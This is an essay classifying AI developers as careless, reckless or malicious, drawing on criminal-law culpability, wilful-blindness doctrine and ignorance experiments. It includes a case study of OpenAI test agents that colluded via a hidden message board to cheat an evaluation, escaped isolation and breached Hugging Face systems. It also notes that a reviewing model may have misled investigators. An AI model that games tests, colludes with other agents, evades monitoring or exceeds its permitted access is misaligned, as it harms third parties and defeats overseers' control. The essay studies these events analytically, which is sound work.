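# Careless, reckless and malicious AI developers: how to tell them apart and what works on each

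## The three kinds of actor and what separates them

Many AI researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, including the loss of human control over AI systems. According to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), the three most cited scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, all signed a 2023 statement on the importance of reducing the risk of extinction from AI. People who share this concern can still disagree about which actors to worry about. A company might train a dangerous system without realising it is dangerous, or it might recognise the danger and continue because a competitor is close behind. Someone might also want to cause harm.

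The three kinds of actor differ in whether they know their AI could cause a catastrophe and whether they want it to. A careless actor builds or releases dangerous AI without knowing about the catastrophic risk. A reckless actor knows about the risk and goes ahead without adequate justification, usually under competitive or financial pressure. A malicious actor wants the harm, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

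A developer who deliberately causes harm as a means to another goal is malicious, even if the goal itself is harmless. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's fictional scenarios, a robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. The company's leaders are malicious because they chose mass death as a way to keep themselves safe. If the same pathogens had leaked from a badly run laboratory, the company would have been careless or reckless, depending on whether it knew how bad the laboratory was.

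A person can hardly want a catastrophe without foreseeing one, because nobody can aim at something they have never thought of. The closest real case is someone who wants to cause mass death but doubts that their plan will work, and that person is malicious regardless of the plan's chance of success.

Each of the three labels describes a developer's attitude to a particular danger at a particular time. The same company can be careless about one danger and reckless about another. A careless developer becomes reckless if it reads a convincing warning and continues anyway without a good reason.

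### Why accident and misuse are not enough

Many accounts of AI risk use only two categories, either accident and misuse or unintentional and intentional. The reckless actor fits badly in both, and different authors classify it differently. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and coded most of them by intent. It classified 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, with the rest unclear. It counts a harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that definition, a company that sells a product for profit, expecting it to do damage, falls in the same category as a terrorist.

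Critch and Tsimerman group knowing acceptance of harm with honest error, whereas the *Repository* groups it with malice. They study events in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone, and they first ask whether there was an intent to kill. In their one unintentional scenario, an economy of machines slowly crowds people out and covers farmland with solar panels until most people starve. Many people in the story accept this as a side effect of industrial progress.

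The forum post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that "accident" excuses negligent or reckless developers, while "misuse" makes them sound like supervillains. Its author expects the typical AI catastrophe to come from such people deploying systems for personal benefit. Some commenters replied that people are often blamed for accidents, and one objected to any sorting by developers' psychology, saying it draws attention away from the AI itself.

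The missing category also makes it harder to assign remedies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) pairs intentional risks with measures such as customer identity checks, detection of malicious use and stronger security around models. It pairs unintentional risks with better accountability and analysis of why past incidents happened. But incident analysis helps a company that did not know what could go wrong, whereas accountability is most useful against one that did.

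### The ladder of mental states in the Model Penal Code

Criminal lawyers have dealt with a similar sorting problem for much longer. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted a model criminal code for US state legislatures. The foreword to its *Model Penal Code* (1985) lists 34 state codes that the code influenced at least in part. Older statutes used words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, had no fixed meaning. Section 2.02 of the Code replaces these words with four defined states of mind. The Code's definition of a "person" includes corporations where relevant.

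| State of mind | Meaning in section 2.02, for a harm that results from conduct | Nearest type of actor |
|---|---|---|
| Negligently | The person should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and is not | Careless |
| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Reckless |
| Knowingly | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain | Reckless, unless the harm is also the aim |
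| Purposely | Causing the harm is the person's conscious object | Malicious |

The Code treats a lapse as negligent or reckless only if it is a "gross deviation" from how a reasonable or law-abiding person would have behaved in that situation.

The *Model Penal Code* assesses the state of mind separately for each important element of an offence. This is useful for AI because every AI company trains and releases its models on purpose, so a company has to be judged by its attitude to the harm. Someone who builds an AI to seize control of a country, and then loses control of the AI, intended the coup but may have been only reckless about what followed. The Code also usually treats a conditional purpose as a purpose. A group that prepares a weapon for use only if a government rejects its demands still counts as having a purpose to use it, even if it hoped the government would give in.

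The ladder is also cumulative, so where a law requires recklessness, proof that the person acted knowingly or purposely is enough. This helps anyone responding to a developer whose motives are unclear, because a rule against reckless release covers a malicious release without further proof of motive.

"Knowingly" has no type of its own among the three. An actor who is practically certain of a catastrophe, does not want it and proceeds anyway is still an actor who accepts a known danger, so it belongs with the reckless. The case is probably rare, because developers who fear catastrophe tend to talk in odds. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a web page by opponents of building superintelligence, attributes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, an estimate of 10 to 25% for a civilisation-level catastrophe.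 That is awareness of a large risk and a long way from practical certainty. (For the existence of a fact, as opposed to a future result, the Code accepts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, a rule that bears on wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of information that would confirm a suspicion.)

The three kinds of actor don't match the legal categories exactly in two places, one of which is carelessness. People are negligent only if they *should* have been aware of the risk, but the careless actor, as defined here, includes both the developer who missed obvious signs and the developer whom nobody could have warned. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little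 harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A court could fairly ask whether a reasonable grazier of 1859 would have foreseen this, but the answer matters much less for prevention, because Austin lacked the same knowledge either way.

Justification is the other imprecise part of the definition. A known risk is reckless only if it is also unjustifiable. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient knows that the patient may die, but nobody calls the surgeon reckless. New Jersey Courts' *Reckless Manslaughter* (2004), a standard jury instruction, quotes the official commentary on the state's code, under which even a substantial risk need not be reckless if the actor is serving a proper purpose. According to the same commentary, no formula can settle which risks are justified. The jury has to evaluate the conduct and decide whether to condemn it.

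An AI company can grant that its work is dangerous and argue that less careful rivals would otherwise develop the same technology first. Such a company is aware of the risk, but may or may not be justified in taking it. Calling the company reckless means claiming that its justification fails, which requires a separate argument.

### Critch and Russell's decision tree

The closest thing to this sorting in the AI literature is the decision tree in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which tries to classify every way AI could harm a society. The method comes from safety engineering, where engineers draw a fault tree by starting from the event they want to avoid and dividing its possible causes at each branch so that none is left out. Critch and Russell's tree has five yes-or-no questions and six endings, which they call Types 1 to 6.

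The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company or a military, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If no such group is, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, and there is no single actor whose state of mind could matter. The remaining questions are all about the group that made the AI.

A harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected", if the creators of an AI system did not expect the system to have a major impact on society. In one illustrative story, a team builds a chatbot that helps people talk through stress. A six-month trial goes well and almost no users regret taking part, so the team puts an open-source version online. Eventually, more than half of people aged 20 to 30 use it regularly. The bot often advises users to get some distance from the source of their stress. One person who hears this may briefly consider quitting a job, but when a whole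 group of friends hears it, they encourage one another, and many of them quit their jobs or leave college. The trial had not recruited groups of friends, so the team could not have predicted this from its own data.

For Type 2, Critch and Russell propose professional standards that push developers to anticipate such outcomes, and technical work on systems that predict and limit their own impact. They also want systems to account for scale. A bot that sends one person to Central Park for lunch is harmless, but a million copies doing so at the same hour would cause a crush.

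If the creators did expect a major impact, but not a substantial risk to society, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected". In the story for this type, a technology giant with over a billion users offers a tool that drafts their emails and privately explains each suggestion. The tool learns from users' approval, and users approve more often when the explanation makes them nervous, for example by warning that a friend might take offence. So it learns to make them nervous. Over several years, a large part of the population grows anxious, secretive and easy to offend. The creators end up wishing they had asked users how they felt about their email, as well as counting how often they used the tool.

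For this type, the remedies are mostly research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to serve its user's real interests. Critch and Russell favour "assistance games", in which the system starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns it from the person's behaviour. Deceiving the person would corrupt the information the system learns from. They admit that a badly specified game can still go wrong, and that simple versions do not handle technology that changes what people want.

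If the creators anticipated harm but did not intend it, the result is Type 4, "willful indifference". In one example, a firm called X-corp runs an automated system that tries out changes to its product and keeps those that attract users. The system ends up gaining users by getting existing ones to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether users benefit, but the strategy is profitable and the firm keeps putting off changing it. One employee brings in an outside auditor, who cannot understand the system. No regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible, so the auditor finds no fault and X-corp keeps growing and harming its users.

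X-corp's own staff have already warned it, so Type 4 calls for industry standards that companies cannot ignore, backed by codes of conduct, regulators, political pressure and law. Critch and Russell compare this to the continuing scrutiny of food and drug companies. They also include interpretability research, which makes an AI system's decisions understandable to people and so makes it harder for an indifferent company to overlook harm.

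When the creators intend harm, the harm is Type 6, state weaponization, if they are mainly state actors, and Type 5, criminal weaponization, if they are not. Critch and Russell give no stories for these types because they think readers can easily imagine examples, such as a delivery drone carrying explosives. To deny criminals dangerous capabilities, they propose that developers combine a model with a filter that refuses dangerous requests, then scramble the combined program so thoroughly that nobody could remove the filter. They say the cryptographic methods with rigorous backing are still too inefficient for practical use. The same tools could stop states that lack strong AI laboratories. For more capable states, they suggest AI that helps negotiate treaties or share control of powerful systems, which they call a long shot.

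The tree's later endings can be grouped by kind of actor. Types 2 and 3 involve careless actors, Type 4 reckless ones, and Types 5 and 6 malicious ones. The remedies fall into roughly the same groups, except that for powerful states Critch and Russell propose changing the incentive to do harm, because nobody can deny those states the capability.

The tree is also coarser than the criminal law in some respects. It has no question about whether the chatbot's creators *should* have foreseen the trouble, or whether a creator who anticipated harm had a good reason to proceed. A developer with an excellent justification would therefore be classed as Type 4, like X-corp. The questions are about an AI's creators, but the main remedy for Type 5 is aimed at outsiders who take someone else's system and alter it. A malicious actor that can get hold of an advanced model doesn't need to be able to train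 one.

### Why the least careful developer matters so much

It might seem natural to judge the danger by how a typical developer behaves. That is a mistake if any one of several developers could cause a catastrophe alone. Suppose there are *n* such developers and that each has its own probability *p* of causing one. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them avoid it is the product of their separate chances of avoiding it, and the combined risk is whatever is left:

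P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth has a 10% chance. The chance that all ten avoid one is 0.999⁹ × 0.9, or about 89.2%, so the combined risk is about 10.8%. Nearly all of it comes from the tenth developer. Making the other nine safe would only reduce the total to 10%, whereas lowering the tenth's risk to 0.1% would reduce it to about 1%. It would take roughly 105 developers at 0.1% to produce as much risk as the one at 10%.

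These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the conclusion depends little on assuming that the ten outcomes are independent. However they are connected, the combined risk must be between 10%, the largest single probability, and 10.9%, the sum of all ten.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes the same point with an example. A research team is excited to release an AI system with biological skills because it would speed up research and might save lives. Other teams think the release is too dangerous, but the least risk-averse team decides for everyone. If someone then uses the system to make a weapon, it is too late to take it back. The paper concludes that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice. In its example, the malicious actor depends on a well-meaning team for the system used to make the weapon.

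The problem can arise even when no one is unusually careless. Bostrom and colleagues model a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone and each estimate a project's value with some random error. If each agent has the same probability *p* of approving a harmful project by mistake, the chance that at least one of *N* agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the project's true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, a lone agent approves it about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four agents does is about half. Agents who understand this "unilateralist's curse" can correct for it by requiring a more favourable estimate before they act, and the estimate they require should be higher when there are more agents.

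Careless developers can still be competent enough to pose a threat. *If Anyone Builds It* gives two examples from other industries. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, after managers had known about and downplayed flaws in its flight control system. Both companies were, and still are, giants of competitive industries. These cases show that the market does not reliably remove companies that cut corners, though two cases cannot show that cutting corners is usually profitable. Incompetence does limit the threat at the extreme, since a group that cannot build or obtain a dangerous system has a *p* close to zero, however bad its intentions.

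### The claim to be tested

If a few actors account for most of the risk, it is important to know what would change their behaviour. The claim to be tested is that each type responds to a different remedy because each lacks something different. The careless actor lacks knowledge, so information should change what it does. The reckless actor has the knowledge but lacks an incentive to act on it, which rules, penalties and cheaper safety measures could supply. The malicious actor lacks goodwill. Outsiders can rarely supply that, so they have to rely on denial of capability, which means keeping dangerous models, chips, materials or knowledge out of its hands. If the claim is right, each remedy should work on the type it fits and have much less effect on the other two.

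*Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (Scholz 1997) reports that US factories became safer after government inspections that ended in a penalty, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. Scholz's explanation is that managers already wanted to avoid the cost of accidents, and inspectors drew their attention to risks they had overlooked. These managers look like careless actors responding to information. The analogy is limited because a factory bears much of the losses from its own accidents, while an AI company would bear only a small fraction of the losses from a global catastrophe.

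Reckless developers take risks because their own interests differ from the public's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes this as a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down for safety loses competitiveness while the benefits go to society at large. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a race in which the loser suffers the disaster just as the winner does, so the size of the disaster does not affect a developer's choice between deploying and waiting. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human players and found that their position in the race and their history with opponents helped to explain unsafe choices, while their measured taste for risk did not predict those choices once these factors were accounted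 for. The analyses were exploratory and the race was a game, but the result is what one would expect if recklessness were mainly a matter of incentives.

The argument about malicious actors rests more on examples. In 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Hendrycks and colleagues say the cult's aim was to bring about the end of the world. A warning that some technology could kill millions would have encouraged such a group. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for AI developers whose systems cause damage. Liability puts pressure on the companies that might supply an attacker, but not on the attacker.

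## Finding out what a developer knew

A developer that knew of a danger needs a different response from one that did not, so the first step is to establish what the developer knew. This is harder to define for a large company than for one person, because one employee may learn of a danger in May and the person making the decision in July may never have heard of it. Whether the company knew then depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

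It helps to break the question into four steps:

1. Write down the specific danger.
2. Find out who in the organisation had evidence of it, and when.
3. Ask whether that evidence reached anyone who could stop or change the work.
4. Ask whether anyone who suspected the danger avoided learning more.

The way step 1 describes the danger can decide the result before anyone looks at the evidence. If the description is as broad as "AI might do something harmful", every AI company has known about the danger for years, but if it is as narrow as "these agents will attack this company next Saturday", nobody ever knows. A useful description would have given a sensible person a reason to act differently.

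The other steps lead to different responses. If nobody had evidence, the developer was careless, perhaps blamelessly. If junior staff had evidence and their superiors did not, the people in charge were still careless, but the organization already had the information they lacked. If the evidence reached someone with authority, the next question is why that person went ahead. Step 4 is included because people can deliberately avoid finding things out.

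### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 joined the attack.

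According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. This was far from a catastrophe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, calls the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI systems. It also says that no human directed the agents' actions, which would rule out malice and leave carelessness or recklessness as the explanation.

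For step 1, the danger is that agents in these tests could get out of their test environment and reach other people's systems. The table covers steps 2 and 3. It relies mostly on OpenAI's two accounts, but the information about the restart approval comes from METR.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. | OpenAI describes no response. |
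| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using a message board and moving through the internal network. | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. |
| 4–6 July | An internal software service crashed under the agents' activity. Responders opened a security incident and found that an intruder had administrator-level control of the service. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board. | Staff took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with new restrictions. |
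| 7 July | OpenAI describes no new information. | OpenAI approved a restart, and the evaluations resumed. |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI did not notice that agents had reached the internet again on 8 July, or that they were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 July. | The evaluations continued. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data. |
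| 19 July | A new alert led responders to unexpected behaviour in an ExploitGym run. | They began stopping the evaluations. |
| 20–21 July | Responders linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach. | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public. |

About six weeks passed between the first observation and the attack, but the most revealing gap is the shorter one between 27 June and 5 July. Responders knew about a message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it on 5 July. OpenAI says the board was "not apparent" to those leaders, which could also be true if somebody had described it in a ticket they never opened.

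Journalists who read the technical report on the day it came out described OpenAI's knowledge very differently. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says the company "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. Both statements can be true because they are about different dangers. Constantin also makes a large assumption by treating what one team saw as the knowledge of the whole company.

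### The case for carelessness

The restart on 7 July was the last recorded decision before the attack. According to OpenAI, the leaders who had handled the outage did not know about the earlier signs. They had found a compromised piece of third-party software, and their teams fixed the flaw they knew about, reported it to the software's developer and rebuilt the service. OpenAI writes that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood".

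OpenAI's behaviour the following week also looks like real ignorance. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, without realising that its own agents were responsible. Those agents were also attacking OpenAI. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they read 956 stored secrets on the company's internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI would have had selfish reasons to stop the agents if it had understood what was going on.

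On this reading, better communication might have prevented the attack. If the May team or the June responders had briefed the people handling the July outage, they would have known that the problem went beyond one faulty service. OpenAI seems to partly agree, since it lists weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings among the causes.

### The case for recklessness

OpenAI deliberately ran the evaluations with reduced safeguards. It left out the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous cybersecurity work, because they would have hidden what the models could do. This is reasonable in a sealed environment, but a developer should stop relying on the environment once anyone on its staff has seen signs that it isn't sealed. One team at OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access in May.

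OpenAI could have watched these evaluations more closely and still measured a model's full ability, because a monitor that only observes would not have lowered any agent's score. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, and it used this on many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

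There is also some evidence about what senior executives knew. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a story by New York Times reporters, says that two employees e-mailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. In a passage of the story reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the employees said that no additional security protocols followed. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

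The reporters saw the messages, which are better evidence than someone's memory of a conversation. But the employees are anonymous, and the published passages paraphrase the executives' reply. The warning was about weak monitoring, so it does not show that any executive knew agents had already got out.

Weak monitoring and escaping agents are separate dangers, so each needs to be judged separately. On the published evidence, the leaders who handled the July outage look careless about the agents' ability to escape. If the e-mails are as the reporters describe them, the executives who received them knew that monitoring was poor and left it that way to meet a deadline. They would then look reckless about monitoring, unless the deadline was a good enough reason.

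The on-call staff of 27 June are harder to classify. Their colleagues had traced the alert to the message board, so the key facts were available to them, and they advised letting the run continue. But recklessness under the *Model Penal Code* requires awareness of the risk, and someone can see agents leaving each other notes and think it odd but harmless. To judge the advice fairly, one would want to know how many similar alerts the staff handled that month and how many turned out to be harmless.

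Hindsight makes this kind of judgement harder. OpenAI's technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says "should have". The difference matters because negligence under the Code depends on what a person *should* have been aware of at the time. Neither version settles that question, because both describe the signals in light of what happened next.

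### What the outside investigators could check

The METR report is independent, but it can show little about what people at OpenAI knew. Three people worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI limited their examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the team's observation in late May and the alert of 19 July. Nearly all the records they read came from 7 July or later, after the restart.

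The investigators and OpenAI also agreed on seven questions, almost all about the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement ruled out assessing OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

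The investigators were also limited in what they could find out about the agents themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. The model they used for this, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, apart from the cases it marks. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction choices partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

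Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting anyone to investigate at all, but object that a company with a lot at stake chose its own investigators and decided what they would see. This objection is strong on the question of awareness, because almost everything in the table about what people knew comes from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how the story sounds. The entries may still be true, and several are embarrassing to the company, but no outsider has confirmed them.

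The METR report contains one clue about what people at OpenAI knew. Several researchers there told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. METR interviewed them after the incident, so the habit may have been common knowledge among researchers before the attack, or they may have learned about it afterwards while going through old records. To find out which, someone would have to ask them when they learned of it.

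The documents that would settle such questions are fairly ordinary ones:

- the messages that the May team sent, and to whom;
- the on-call log for 27 June;
- the notes from the security incident of 5 July;
- the request for the restart on 7 July, with the name of the person who approved it and the information that person had.

A voluntary investigation gets a company's internal documents only if the company hands them over, but a prosecutor can demand them. According to Sabin, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August 2026, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents.

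### Collective knowledge

Courts have had to decide what a company knows when its employees each know only a part. The best-known American case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1987. Banks had to report any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000. One customer repeatedly avoided a report by giving a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000 but totalling more. The bank failed to report 31 of these withdrawals, and a jury convicted it.

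The trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew them all. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide their work, and the knowledge needed for it, into small pieces. Without such a rule, a company could escape responsibility by keeping its employees poorly informed.

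The offence required the bank to have broken the law wilfully, and its employees' combined knowledge could not prove that by itself. The jury therefore also had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a different appeals court refused to accept a contractor's collective knowledge as proof that it had knowingly made false claims.

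If a court applied the *Bank of New England* instruction to OpenAI, it would combine what the May team knew about the forbidden internet access, what the June responders knew about the message board, and what the July responders knew about the compromised service. OpenAI would be treated as having known all of this before it restarted the evaluations on 7 July, which is a much worse position than the one the leaders of its incident response described. The court would still have to ask whether the company had been flagrantly indifferent, and the repairs of 5 and 6 July would count in its favour.

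Collective knowledge is a good rule for deciding who should be liable for a harm, but it is less useful for predicting what would have prevented it. Perhaps no one at OpenAI ever had all three pieces of information, and a person can't act on knowledge that exists only because the law adds together what different employees know. If so, the company failed to communicate internally, and the fix is to make sure that such pieces of information reach the same person. A heavy penalty might push a company to improve its communication, but only if its managers realise that this is the weak point.

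The rule can also reward developers for not checking, unless the law deals with deliberate ignorance too. A company that installs more monitoring and hires more people to read the alerts will "know" more, so it is easier to hold responsible than a company that doesn't look.

### Wilful blindness

The US Supreme Court set out a test for deliberate ignorance in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its appearance. The fryer, bought in Hong Kong, had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any US patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer found no infringement. When SEB sued, Pentalpha argued that it had not known about the patent.

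The Court held that wilful blindness counts as knowledge if two conditions are met:

1. The defendant believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Pentalpha met both requirements. Its chief executive held US patents and understood that products made for foreign markets usually lack US markings. The company also had no obvious reason to withhold information from the lawyer, except to be able to claim ignorance later.

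The Supreme Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence, neither of which involves taking deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. It rejected the lower court's view that "deliberate indifference to a known risk" was enough. Its test is also stricter than the *Model Penal Code*'s high-probability rule, which requires no act of avoidance.

The published evidence about OpenAI does not meet this test. The May team could well have believed that agents were getting out, since they had seen it happen, but nobody has described them avoiding further information. The on-call staff let a run continue after responders had investigated it, which is different from refusing to investigate. The absence of reasoning monitors comes closer, but it would meet the test only if someone at OpenAI thought it highly likely that agents were escaping and left the monitors off for that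 reason. The executives' reported reply to the two employees suggests a different motive, speed.

Different evidence could change this. It would be serious if a developer told staff to stop reading certain logs, cancelled a monitoring project after its first worrying result, or asked a safety team to approve a restart without telling it about the earlier alerts. The last is close to what Pentalpha did to its lawyer. But such cases are probably a small part of the problem, because most people who would rather not know something simply don't ask, and never do anything as clear as this.

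### Experiments on chosen ignorance

Economists and psychologists have studied this milder kind of avoidance in laboratory games. The standard design comes from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), by Dana, Weber and Kuang. One participant, the chooser, picks between two options that decide how much money the chooser and an anonymous stranger receive. In the basic version, the chooser can see all the amounts. Option A gives the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gives each of them $5. In this version, 74% of choosers picked the fair option, B.

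In the hidden version, the chooser still gets $6 from A and $5 from B, but does not know what the stranger will get. There are two equally likely cases:

| | Chooser gets | Stranger gets, case 1 | Stranger gets, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Case 1 is the same as the basic version. In case 2, A is better for both people, so there is no conflict. The chooser can find out which case applies by clicking a button, which is free.

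Anyone who cares about the stranger should click, because a chooser who knows the amounts can make sure the stranger gets $5. A chooser who does not look gives the stranger $3 on average whichever option they pick, so taking the extra dollar for themselves seems to do no harm on average. About 44% of choosers did not click. Among choosers who were in fact in case 1, only 38% picked the fair option, compared with 74% when the same amounts were visible without clicking.

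Those groups were small, with fewer than 20 choosers in each, but many researchers have since run versions of the game. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 56 estimates of the effect, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided the free information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. That effect is smaller than the 36 points in the original experiment, but still substantial.

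These figures also give a rough estimate of how much it would help to force the information on people. Suppose the 60% who looked behaved as they would have if someone had told them. Then all of the 15.6-point drop comes from the 40% who did not look, and 15.6 divided by 40 is 0.39. So about four in ten of those who avoided the information would have acted generously if they had been told, and the other six would have behaved the same way regardless. Vu and colleagues also found that people who chose to look were about 7 points more generous than people who received the information automatically, which suggests that people who look are already more considerate.

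If developers were like these participants, "careless" would cover two different groups. Some would change course once they had the facts, and others would have been protecting a decision they had already made. One way to tell them apart is to give a developer the information and watch what it does next.

### From the laboratory to a company

The game removes the innocent explanations for not knowing, because the information is free, immediate and certain to be correct, and the participant has nothing else to do. When people still avoid it, the most likely reason is that they would rather not know. The participants are also ordinary people, so a company can have this problem without having unusually bad staff.

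In a company, innocent explanations are possible again. Monitoring takes money and computing power, it produces false alarms, and somebody has to read the results. OpenAI says that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on coding agents rather than research workloads, which may have been an ordinary choice of priorities. An outsider who sees only that a monitor was missing cannot tell such a choice from avoidance. The experiments do not help, because an average of 40% among thousands of strangers cannot be used to work out why one particular team left a tool switched off.

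The stakes also differ, and it is unclear whether this makes AI developers more or less likely than participants to avoid the truth. A participant who avoids it gains a dollar and can never be hurt by doing so. An AI developer could gain or lose billions from a release date, which is a much stronger reason to avoid the truth. But the developer also has a strong reason to find out, because its staff would be among the victims of a global catastrophe and a smaller accident can damage the company itself, as the attack on OpenAI's own systems did.

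Finally, the same person in the game decides whether to look and then acts on what they have seen. In a company, one person may choose what to monitor, another may read the alerts, and a third may approve the next run, so people can end up ignorant without anyone having chosen it. Dana, Weber and Kuang tested a version in which two people shared the decision and the unfair outcome occurred only if both picked it. Choosers were more selfish than when they decided alone. This suggests that sharing responsibility makes people less considerate of others, but the pairs were strangers in a laboratory, with no manager, deadline or colleagues to warn them.

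## Informing developers who do not see the danger

A developer who does not know about a danger may change its plans as soon as someone points it out. Informing developers is also easier than regulating them, so it makes sense to try it early. Its effect depends on how many developers are still unaware and whether they act differently once informed.

### Who is still unaware

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

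| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is | 63% | 21% |
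| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

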